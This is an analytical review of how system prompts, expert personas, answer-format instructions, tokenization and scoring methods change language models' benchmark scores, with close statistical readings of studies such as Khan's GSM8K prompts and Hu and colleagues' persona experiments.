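| Model | Length of answers by default | Long tasks by default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 | Can be proactive and persistent |
| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, with much formatting | More likely to stop and ask a question |
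| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise than earlier models | May propose a next step and wait for approval |

An instruction to "be concise" could make some of GPT-5.6's answers too short, help with GPT-6 Astra, and be unnecessary again with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore tells developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider such instructions. For long tasks, it suggests telling the model to make reasonable assumptions and keep working until the task is complete. A developer who had told GPT-5.6 to ask for permission more often might now need to give nearly the opposite instruction.

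Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, gives similar examples from coding. Earlier models needed encouragement to run tests, but GPT-6 Astra runs them without it, so the old instruction can lead to unnecessary testing. Strong language that stopped an earlier model from acting without permission can make GPT-6 Astra stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue. Provencher also notes that people working on the same project may use different models, and that guidance which helps the smaller Sol or Luna models may constrain Astra too much. This would be a prompt-by-model interaction among models in use at the same time, but Provencher gives no measurements.

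Switching to GPT-6.2 can also move the system prompt, even if the developer changes only the model's name. OpenAI's main API has a field for instructions, and starting with GPT-6.2 it places that field's text after the rest of the input. To keep lasting instructions at the start, the developer has to put them in a developer message. Otherwise, a before-and-after comparison may mix the effect of the new model with the effect of the new position.

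Developers like OpenAI and Cursor see far more of their models' work than outside researchers do, so their reports deserve some weight. But OpenAI's advice includes no scores apart from the ranges for GPT-5.6, and it doesn't report how an old and a new model each performed with the same two prompts. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in presenting each new model as needing less help.

### A rule-heavy mathematics prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-5

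One study, *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025), does publish scores for three prompts on older and newer models. It tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One prompt was the bare question. Another added "Let's think step-by-step" and asked for the reasoning followed by a clear final answer.

The longest prompt told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gave it four rules. It had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid any outside common sense, show all its arithmetic and put "Final Answer:" before its answer. Khan tested all the models on the same 100 problems and then ran GPT-5 on 1,317:

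| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, but GPT-5 scored 2.36 points lower with the rules on the larger set. According to Khan, the rules kept GPT-4o from making unjustified assumptions but made GPT-5 read the problems too literally.

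The rules helped GPT-4o with a problem about party bags. A host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The correct answer is 12 bags, which cost $24 at $2 each. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice and calculated 9 bags. With the rules, it multiplied 16 by 0.75 once and got the right answer.

GPT-5 makes a different kind of error with the rules. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is 1 year old, and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. The expected answer for Brandon's phone is 8 years, since most people take "two times older" to mean twice as old. GPT-5 instead added 2 years to Suzy's 1, which made Ben's phone 3 years old, and its recorded answer for Brandon's was 12.

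In another problem, a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 replied that it couldn't determine the total, because "the same price" might mean the same $30 total as Monday. In a third problem, a $40 shirt is 25% off, with another 10% off the sale price. GPT-5 stopped at $30 on the grounds that the problem gave no number for the sale price. It solved all three problems with the step-by-step prompt. We would expect these mistakes from a model that follows a ban on common sense.

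The evidence for a gain with GPT-4o is weak. Khan describes four problems that GPT-4o solved with the rules but failed with the step-by-step prompt. If the reverse never happened, an exact paired test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Khan's breakdown of the errors by type suggests that GPT-4o actually solved six problems only with the rules and two only with the step-by-step prompt, which gives p = 0.29.

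Khan's examples don't strengthen the case much. The paper works through four GPT-4o problems, and the step-by-step prompt led to the right answer on two of them. A third problem asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. Khan marks 17 as wrong, although the differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 make it the natural continuation. The rule stated in the problem gives 18 but doesn't fit the earlier terms.

The result is statistically stronger for GPT-5. GPT-5 made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt. Even if it missed no problem under both prompts, which is the least favourable case, p is about 0.008 and the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.7 to 4.0 points. But this loss is relative to the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 scored 94.00% both with the rules and with the bare question, so the prompt effect of the rules was zero.

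The rules raised GPT-4o's score from 88% with the bare question to 97%, and this gain is significant however many errors the two conditions share (p ≤ 0.035). Khan's data therefore support the claim that the rules helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5. They give weaker support to the claim that the rules helped GPT-4o and harmed GPT-5.

Part of GPT-4o's gain may come from the scoring. Khan's program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", then for an answer in a mathematical box, and otherwise took the last number in the reply. Only the rule prompt included an instruction to write "Final Answer:". In a reply such as "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)", the last number is 40, so the program could mark a correct answer wrong under the other two prompts. The scoring can't easily explain why GPT-5 did worse with the rules, because it favoured the rule prompt.

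Other weaknesses affect all the results. Khan ran each problem once with each prompt, so we don't know how many answers would change in a second run. The rules appear in the same text as the question, probably in the user's message, and they might have a different effect in a system prompt. The rule prompt combines a persona, a ban on common sense, a request for steps and an answer format, and Khan did not test these parts separately.

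It is also unclear which model produced the GPT-5 scores. Khan gives the version as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", which is dated about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, and does not explain the discrepancy.

Khan concludes that more capable models will do best with simpler prompts. But Khan tested only three models, all from one company, and in Cheng and Mastropaolo's coding tests the Qwen model that gained from extra instructions was the largest. The content of the instructions may matter more than their number. Cheng and Mastropaolo asked models to reason before writing code, which a large model can do well, while Khan prohibited common sense, which GPT-5 was already using well.

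## Knowing the answer and giving it in the required form

A system prompt can change a model's score without changing the model's knowledge, because most scoring rules accept an answer only in certain forms. Khan's rule, for example, searches for the words "Final Answer:". **Format compliance** means giving the answer in the form the scorer expects. If a prompt lowers one model's format compliance and leaves another's unchanged, the gap between their scores changes even if neither model's knowledge has changed.

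The argument that lost format explains part of a lost score has three premises:

1. The scorer gives credit only for replies in certain forms.
2. A system prompt can lead a model away from those forms, especially a model that is weak at following instructions.
3. Some of the replies in the wrong form contain the right answer.

If all three premises are true, part of the weaker model's drop in score comes from the form of its answers rather than a lack of knowledge. Answer extraction satisfies premise 1 by design, while judge scoring is more tolerant of answers in the wrong form. A tester can check premise 3 by reading the replies. Premise 2 needs the most evidence because it would make a prompt affect two models differently.

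Models differ in format compliance. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) compares a Qwen model with a Llama model on fact-checking, with answers given as either labels or codes. Across two datasets, 6.5% to 14.0% of the Llama model's observations contained an invalid answer, compared with at most 0.1% of the Qwen model's. Each observation combines answers about two sources, so the rate for single answers is lower. The Llama model failed more often with codes on one dataset and with labels on the other. The study varied the answer format but not the system prompt, so it supports only part of premise 2.

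### A worked example with unreadable replies

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 questions with and without a system prompt. A program extracts the letters, and a person then reads every reply that the program could not:

| | Counted right | Unreadable | Unreadable but right | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 150 (75%) | 4 | 3 | 153 (76.5%) |
| With the prompt | 138 (69%) | 26 | 18 | 156 (78%) |

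The measured prompt effect is (138 − 150)/200, or −6 points. But the model gave three more right answers with the prompt than without it, so the effect on knowledge is +1.5 points. The 7.5-point difference comes from right answers that the program couldn't read, which rose from 3 to 18.

A gain of three answers is too small to distinguish from zero. Even if the prompt changed no other answers, an exact paired test would give p = 0.25. The tester should conclude that the prompt harmed the model's format compliance and had no clear effect on its knowledge.

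Now suppose a second model always uses the right format and also gains 1.5 points. The measured prompt-by-model interaction is then 7.5 points, although the prompt affected both models' knowledge equally.

Leaving out the unreadable replies doesn't fully solve the problem. The model was right in 150 of 196 readable replies without the prompt (76.5%) and 138 of 174 with it (79.3%), an apparent gain of 2.8 points. This estimate is too high because only 69% of the unreadable replies with the prompt were right, compared with 79% of the readable ones.

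Which figure to use depends on the purpose. If a product passes the model's letter to another program, an unreadable reply is a real failure, and −6 points describes the harm. If the tester wants to know which model understands more chemistry, +1.5 is the better figure.

### System prompts that state the answer format

A system prompt can also raise a model's score by telling it what format its answer should take. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, found that models frequently gave correct answers in the wrong format. They put a system prompt with the required format before each question and repeated the instruction after it. They report that this significantly reduced answer extraction failures and especially helped models that are weaker at following instructions, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

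Another model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, normally put its answer letter between two special markers. With the system prompt, it also put parentheses around the letter, so the same program could read its answers and the other models'.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, had a similar problem. They gave models worked examples that ended with a phrase such as "So the answer is (a)". The examples alone didn't make Qwen2.5-7B follow the format, so they added a system prompt that required it. They left the system prompt out of another test, TruthfulQA, because Llama-3.2-3B reliably followed the format there.

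We expect such a prompt to raise scores more for a model that often misses the format than for one that already follows it. Neither paper gives accuracy both with and without the system prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also hard to predict which models will benefit. In the fact-checking study, the Llama model was the one that missed the format, while here a Qwen model needed the extra help.

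These system prompts can include a persona as well as a format instruction. For MMLU-Pro, Chen and colleagues told the model that it was "a trivia expert who knows everything" and then asked for an answer in a form such as "(A)". If a prompt like this raises a score, a tester who hasn't tried the two parts separately could credit the persona with a gain that came from the format instruction.

### Twelve prompt templates under two scoring methods

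The best-known evidence for the format explanation comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which varied the user's prompt, not the system prompt. Its 12 templates, produced with GPT-4o, differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and how they asked for the reply.

The experiments used seven models. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three asked for free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA). The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the differences between templates.

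Hua and colleagues first scored the answers with traditional methods, using log-probabilities for the multiple-choice tests (possible only with the open models) and fixed rules for NarrativeQA and MATH. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written replies.

The choice of scoring method made an enormous difference for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation only 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, but this is impossible with such a small standard deviation over 12 templates. It may be a misprint for 0.017.)

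The order of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this by averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. The correlation is 1 if both templates put the models in the same order, and swapping two adjacent models out of four lowers it to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Traditional scoring | Judge scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
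| OpenbookQA | four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and the three closed models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

SimpleQA had no traditional scoring method, and its correlation with the judge was 0.81.

The MATH result shows that a fixed rule can work as well as a judge. The rule simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer, so it could accept a correct answer in many forms.

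On GPQA Diamond, the four open models reached a correlation of only 0.50 even with the judge, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. This is slightly lower than it would be if every pair of templates disagreed about the order of both the top two and the bottom two models. The correlation for all seven models was 0.90, but that doesn't show that the order of the open models is stable. If the closed models are clearly better, they will rank above the open ones with every template, which raises the correlation.

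The other result comes from human grading. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each benchmark and had annotators judge one model's replies to all 12 templates. On 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. Replies that an automatic scorer couldn't read can't explain this, because people judged the answers.

The 52% figure makes the instability look larger than it is, because one different result out of 12 is enough to break perfect agreement. The annotations have a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.67, which implies that two templates gave different results on at most about 16% of the questions on average. Agreement was much higher on easier questions, with identical results for 86% of the ARC-Challenge sample. Gemma 2 may have been guessing on many GPQA questions, in which case almost any change to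 the prompt could change the guess.

A model can give different answers and keep about the same accuracy because the changes largely cancel out in the average score. But when two models have similar scores, a few changed answers can reverse their order. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so such reversals could easily explain much of the low correlation.

The results show that the scoring method caused most of the instability on ARC-Challenge and a large part of it on the other two multiple-choice tests. They don't show that a system prompt's opposite effects on two models usually have the same cause.

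### Why log-probability scores also change

Hua and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to scoring methods that miss correct answers worded in unexpected ways. That can't explain their largest effect, the standard deviation of 0.28 on ARC-Challenge, because it was measured with log-probability scoring, which doesn't use the model's written reply.

A related problem could explain it, namely that the scorer checked for the answer in a form the model wasn't going to use. Gemma 2's lowest accuracy was 25%, which is what guessing would give on a question with four options, yet its written replies were right about 90% of the time with every template. With the worst template, the probabilities of the options must have contained almost no information about the answer the model would have written.

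The comparison with the judge also changes both the scoring method and what is scored, since the judge reads a written reply instead of a set of probabilities. A model that writes a reply may work through the problem first, which could also make its answers more stable.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, offer a way to test part of this explanation. They add up the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options. The rest of the probability belongs to other text, which may include synonyms of an option, such as "bathtub" for "whirlpool bath". Let m be the total for the listed options, p₁ the probability of the most likely option and p₂ that of the second. Synonyms cannot have changed which option wins if

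1 − m < p₁ − p₂

If the only two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, 0.10 is left for other text. Even if all of that text were other wordings of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In the earlier H2O example, the four letters had a total probability of 0.29. The remaining 0.71 is far more than B's lead of 0.15 over C, so other wordings could have changed the result.

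Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA. Listing the answer options in the prompt greatly increased the total probability the models gave to those options. But accuracy fell substantially for some models, including OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which had no instruction training, so failing to use the expected form was not the only problem. The models with instruction training generally did better when the prompt listed the options. The same change to a prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, even when it makes both more likely to answer in the expected form.

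These models date from 2020 to 2022, and today's chat models have all had instruction training, but the result still shows that log-probability scores can change for reasons other than the form of the answer.

Formatting still matters in more recent tests that score only the next token. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) counts a model as right only if the correct answer is its most probable next token. Adding the chat template raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.0% on English multiple-choice questions and from 33.5% to 80.5% on a version with symbols. A model about to write "The answer is B" would fail this test even if B were correct, so some of the gain probably comes from giving answers in the required form.

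*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) separates the two effects a little better. The wrong chat template lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 5.8 points when the model answered freely. If the template had mainly stopped the model from choosing a letter, we would expect a much smaller loss with free answers. Switching between multiple choice and free answers changed accuracy by 64 points, far more than the template did.

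### Letters, answer text and other output formats

Some studies vary the required format directly. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, tested 15 formats on Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated what each model would have scored if all its replies had followed the format:

estimated true score = counted score / share of replies in the right format

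In the worked example, this gives 69% / 0.87, or 79.3%, for the model with the system prompt. Leaving out the unreadable replies gives the same figure. It is too high because both methods treat the readable replies as a random sample of all replies, but a model may be more likely to break the required format on hard questions.

Even after this correction, the format made a large difference. Mistral's estimated accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 58.69% when it had to answer with a letter and 4.22% when it had to write out the text of the option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two estimates differed by 19 points.

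Mistral's score of 4.22% can't be a measure of its knowledge, because choosing options at random would score much higher. The score may be so low partly because the method gives a zero when no reply follows the required format. Thirty percent of the multiple-choice estimates are unreliable by Do and colleagues' own criterion, which accounts only for sampling error.

Do and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to mark its final answer on MMLU questions in seven different ways, such as bold type or double brackets. On average, 73% of its replies followed the instruction. This rose to 79% with one worked example and 85% with five. After they trained the model on 6,500 examples in these formats, it rose to 99.6%, and the standard deviation of the estimated scores across formats fell from 15.3 points to 0.8. This is good evidence that the earlier differences in score were not differences in knowledge.

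In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) added simple instructions to questions from MMLU-Pro and four other benchmarks. In the simplest comparison, models gave either the letter of the right option or its text. Qwen2.5-14B scored 75% with letters and 55% with text, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 79% and 78%. The change in format required no extra knowledge, but it increased the larger model's lead from 4 points to 23. The results also show an 11-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B, but this is the only positive number among 18 models and may be missing a minus sign.

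Other instructions in the study required more work, such as writing the answer backwards. A model can know the answer and still fail these tasks, so the larger losses on them measure another skill as well as format compliance.

Some instructions did not apply to the question, such as an instruction to write numerical answers in words when the right answer isn't a number. These instructions should not have changed the model's answer, but they still lowered scores by a further 5–30%. The model may have changed the form of its answer anyway, or the extra text may have distracted it.

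Murthy and colleagues sorted the errors into instruction errors and knowledge errors. A model makes an instruction error when it gives an option's letter instead of its text, or gives the right text without the required change. It makes a knowledge error when it chooses a wrong option, even if it then follows the instruction perfectly. One reply can contain both. A program could classify about 80% of the errors without a judge. The instructions in this study were part of the task, but a similar analysis would work well for system prompts.

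### Option labels and how the tokenizer splits them

A model can also answer in the right form but give the wrong letter because of how the prompt labels the options. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images. They combined four kinds of labels (A, a, 1 and I), four kinds of punctuation around them and three ways to separate the options into 48 formats. They asked each question several times with the options in different places to cancel out any preference for a position.

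The format had a large effect on some models. On one dataset, changing the format raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by nearly 50 points and moved it from second-to-last place to first.

The strict scoring could have caused many format failures, since "A" counted as right but "A." did not. But Rosenthal and colleagues measured how often each model gave a valid label, and most did so nearly 100% of the time. The main exception was LLaVA-1.5, whose rate fell as low as 56% with lowercase letters. The researchers conclude that failures to follow the instruction played only a minor role.

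They trace part of the effect to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so that the token "A" never appears in the question, although the model has to give it as the answer. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the formats in which this happened with those in which the label kept its own token:

| Model | Average change in accuracy when the label has no token of its own |
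|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | −43.4 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | −30.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | −18.3 points |
| Phi-3.5 (2024) | −5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | +0.9 points |
| Phi-4 (2025) | +4.2 points |

The seventh model, Gemma 3, has a tokenizer that kept the label separate in every format, and its accuracy varied the least. This is some of the clearest evidence that a neutral change to a prompt can greatly harm one model without harming another.

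The tokenizer doesn't explain everything. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists for "(A" and "A" had almost nothing in common in LLaVA-1.5 and were fairly similar in Phi-4, as we would expect from the two models' scores. But the similarity was about as low in Qwen2.5-VL as in LLaVA-OneVision, and Qwen2.5-VL's score didn't drop.

Some labels also worked better than others even when the tokenizer handled them equally well. Accuracy was higher with labels that received more decisive attention from certain parts of the model, and the correlation was 0.93 on both datasets tested. It is based on only four or five sets of labels, so it is suggestive at best.

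Newer models may be less sensitive to format. Across the 48 formats, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on one of the datasets, and GPT-5.2-nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4%. The dataset has only 192 questions, so the best and worst of 48 results would differ somewhat by chance even if format had no effect.

A system prompt doesn't usually change the option labels, so this mechanism can't explain most of the effects in earlier sections. But it shows that a model can identify the right answer and still give the wrong letter, even when its reply is readable. A judge that sees only the letter "C" can't distinguish this labelling error from a failure to identify the answer.

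### How to separate lost form from lost knowledge

Three checks can show how much of a prompt effect comes from the form of the answers.

The first is to report the rate of unreadable replies for every model and prompt. *Intention Collapse* (2026) does this for multiple-choice tests by reporting, alongside accuracy, the share of replies that end in a single valid option. This matters because invalid answers can be common and their number can depend on the design of the prompt, as originally happened in the multiple-choice experiment in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026).

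If the rate of unreadable replies is close to zero with and without the system prompt, they can't explain the effect. Otherwise, the rate limits how much they can contribute to it. In the worked example, a tester who knew only that 4 replies were unreadable in one condition and 26 in the other could conclude that the effect on knowledge was between −8 and +7 points. The tester would have to read the replies to narrow this range.

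The tester should also record why a reply was unreadable. When Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer outside its assigned expertise, for example, it was not giving a right answer in the wrong form. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) uses a fixed rule to separate technical failures, statements that the model cannot answer, and replies without a single clear answer. Failures, such as replies that reached the length limit without an answer, made up 11.0% of Qwen3.5's replies when the prompt contained no evidence about the question and 0.4% when it contained complete evidence. For Nemotron, another open model, the rate was 0.0% in both cases. An unreadable reply from Qwen3.5 may therefore mean that the model never reached an answer.

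The second check is to have a judge rescore the same stored replies that the program scored, so that only the scoring method changes. If a system prompt's effect disappears, the prompt had changed the form of the answers. If the effect remains, the prompt probably changed the answers themselves.

The judge also adds some noise. In Hua and colleagues' study, the standard deviation across templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge answers was 0.020 when the model judged them itself and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Pagadala and colleagues made sure that no model was the only judge of its own replies. Having people check a sample is also sensible, especially of the replies on which the program and the judge disagree.

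The third check is to restate the format after the question, as Chen and colleagues did. A tester can run each model with and without the system prompt, and with and without a final line such as "End with 'Answer:' and one letter". If the system prompt lowers the score only when that line is missing, the likely cause is that the model no longer gives its answers in the required format.

Restating the format doesn't always help. Do and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same instruction three times, and it followed most formats better, with less variation in its scores between them. But when the instruction was to fill in a placeholder, repeating it made it unclear which one to fill. Restating the format also changes the prompt, so it could affect the model's reasoning as well as the format of its answer.

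No study discussed here ran these three checks on a system prompt that raised one model's score and lowered another's. *One Battle After Another* (2025) reports such a prompt, which described the requirements of a multi-turn task. Removing it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score more than any other model's, while Llama 4 improved by about 2% on one measure. But this benchmark and the one Dong and colleagues used to test personas both measure instruction-following, so neither gives a separate score for knowledge.

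The format explanation therefore remains untested for the clearest case, the coding prompt that harmed Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and helped the 32B model. The small model may have written some of its supposedly private reasoning into the program, which could have stopped a correct solution from running, or it may have written worse code. Reading the 20 solutions that failed only with the longer prompt would probably show which happened.

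## Whether stronger instruction-following protects a model or exposes it

In Cheng and Mastropaolo's coding tests, a longer system prompt harmed the smallest model and helped the largest, which suggests that following instructions well protects a model. But GPT-5 lost points on Khan's mathematics problems because it followed the prompt too literally, which suggests the opposite.

### Three abilities and two hypotheses

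A model's score with a system prompt depends on whether it can solve the task, whether it follows the prompt's instructions, and whether following them makes it worse at the task. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to write like a pirate, and the user asks a chemistry question. One model ignores the instruction and gets the chemistry right. Another writes like a pirate but makes a mistake it would have avoided in plain English. A better model does both well. MMLU would measure only the chemistry, and IFEval only the instruction-following. To find out whether following the instruction makes the answers worse, a tester has to ask the same questions with and without it, and also check whether the model followed it.

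There are two rival hypotheses about which models a system prompt harms. According to the **weak-follower hypothesis**, a model that is poor at following instructions copes badly with extra ones. It may apply a rule where it doesn't belong or lose track of the question. According to the **interference hypothesis**, acting on instructions gets in the way of recalling facts, so a model that takes little notice of a persona is safer than one that adopts it fully. They make opposite predictions:

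| | Weak-follower hypothesis | Interference hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Which model loses most? | The worst at following instructions | The best at following instructions |
| What does more instruction training do? | Shrinks the loss | Increases the loss |
| What if a model trained to obey system prompts gets the persona there instead of in the user's message? | Less harm, or no difference | More harm |

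Both hypotheses could be true, each for different prompts. They are hard to test by comparing two existing models, because the model that follows instructions better is often also larger, newer and more knowledgeable.

### Expert personas on six models

The most direct evidence comes from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). It tested six open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and two "reasoning-distilled" models, a Qwen and a Llama that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Eight of the 12 personas were experts, such as a mathematician or a software engineer, and the others were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. Each persona was written at three lengths, about 150, 75 and 5 tokens, with the shortest being prompts such as "You are a mathematician."

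The shortest expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. But the safety monitor persona made the model refuse more harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9% with the longest version of the persona and by about half as much with the shortest.

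These figures are probably for Qwen2.5-7B alone. In the full results, that model's MMLU baseline is 71.7%, while the five models listed average only 61%. The refusal rates also exactly match 42 and 56 of JailbreakBench's 79 prompts. The drop on MMLU is far too large to be chance, because the test has 14,042 questions. The gain in refusals is much less precise, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 33 points when the answers are not paired.

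Hu and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations, matching personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including extracting information from a text (+0.65 on the 10-point scale). Scores fell in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). Each category has only ten questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a mathematics persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics persona that prioritised correctness, it added 3 and 6 to get "9 outcomes" that total less than 3, when there is only one. This is a mistake in reasoning rather than a failure to recall a fact.

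Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model acquired each ability. A model learns facts in pretraining, from vast amounts of text, and learns style and safe refusals in later instruction training. They suggest that a persona activates instruction-following behaviour at the expense of factual recall. This would also explain why longer personas lowered MMLU scores more and improved safety more. But Hu and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, and longer prompts differ from shorter ones in more than the amount of instruction they contain.

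### Which models lost most on MMLU

Hu and colleagues claim that models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lose more on MMLU and gain more on safety. They ordered the models by how they understood each one's training, from Mistral, which has no default system prompt, to Llama. They didn't measure how well each model followed instructions. Their MMLU scores allow a closer look at the claim:

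| Model | Usual setting | Empty system prompt | Average over 12 personas | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | – | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The first three models fit the claim, with losses of 1.4, 2.7 and 22.1 points from the matching persona, but a random ordering of three models would match it one time in six. The distilled models don't fit it. DeepSeek advised users of R1 to avoid system prompts, and these models were trained on R1's reasoning, so they probably had little training in following system prompts. The distilled Qwen model still lost 18.2 points, the second-largest loss, as the weak-follower hypothesis would predict.

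The order reverses for the written answers on MT-Bench. With matching personas, Mistral's average fell from 8.74 to 7.16, Qwen's barely changed (7.56 to 7.53), and Llama's rose from 7.23 to 7.46. Mistral supposedly had the least system-prompt training and Llama the most, so here the least-trained model lost the most and the most-trained one gained. But Mistral's baseline is suspiciously high for a model that scored 12 points below Qwen on MMLU, and if it is inflated, Mistral's loss is exaggerated.

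The safety results fit the claim better. Average refusal rates rose by 1.9 points for Mistral, 7.0 for Qwen and 9.1 for Llama. But Mistral already refused about 94% of the requests in two of the three tests, so it had less room to improve.

Hu and colleagues found that a persona helped Llama more and hurt it less when placed in the system prompt rather than the user's message. The position made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral. The Llama result can be true alongside the claim that heavy system-prompt training makes a persona more harmful, although the two seem to conflict. Llama could lose more than Mistral in either position and still lose less with the persona in the system prompt than in the user's message.

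The finding is a problem for the interference hypothesis, however. If Llama's training makes it obey system prompts especially well, a persona in the system prompt should interfere more with its recall. Perhaps this training also teaches a model to keep the persona separate from the question, so that it can obey the prompt without harming its recall.

### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

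Unreadable replies can't explain the MMLU losses, because Hu and colleagues used log-probability scoring. But this method can also give a low score to a model that can answer correctly, as it did with Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge.

Something similar may have happened to Llama. There was no expert persona for MMLU's social science or "other" categories, so Hu and colleagues used the helpful-assistant persona for both. Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science but only from 74.2% to 68.0% on the "other" category.

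It is hard to see why the same few sentences would erase one kind of knowledge and leave the other almost intact. A model that had lost all its knowledge would also score about 25% by guessing, and 21.8% is clearly below that, since the standard error for roughly 3,000 questions is about 0.8 points. Llama may have given the highest probability to the same letter on nearly every question, or the test may have had an error. Asking the model to write out its answers would help show whether it still knew them.

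The empty system prompt is another reason for doubt, because it lowered Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points even though it contains no instructions that could interfere with recall in the proposed way. The other three models that Hu and colleagues tested this way lost 0.4 to 2.1 points. Part of a persona's effect may therefore come from removing the default text that the model usually sees.

Hu and colleagues also trained the models to show persona behaviour without a persona in the prompt. If acting like an expert interfered with recall, the training should have lowered MMLU scores too. Qwen's score did fall, from 71.7% to 67.4%, but Llama and the distilled Qwen model, which had lost the most from persona prompts, stayed at 68.4% and 52.6%. This suggests that these two models' losses came from the prompt's text rather than from the behaviour. However, the training also left Llama's safety and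 MT-Bench scores almost unchanged, so it may not have taught Llama much persona behaviour.

For the reasoning-distilled models, however, Hu and colleagues report that every persona improved MT-Bench results in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise matched the question. They suggest that any long, structured text triggers the reasoning habits these models learned from R1. On the overall average, though, only the distilled Llama model gained from the personas (6.51 to 6.75). The distilled Qwen model fell from 6.78 to 6.73, and its mathematics score dropped by more than a point.

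Both distilled models refused almost no harmful requests, with or without a persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lost safety training. Their 256-token limit on replies could also explain it, since it may have cut off a reasoning model before it finished its reasoning.

### Using a persona only when it helps

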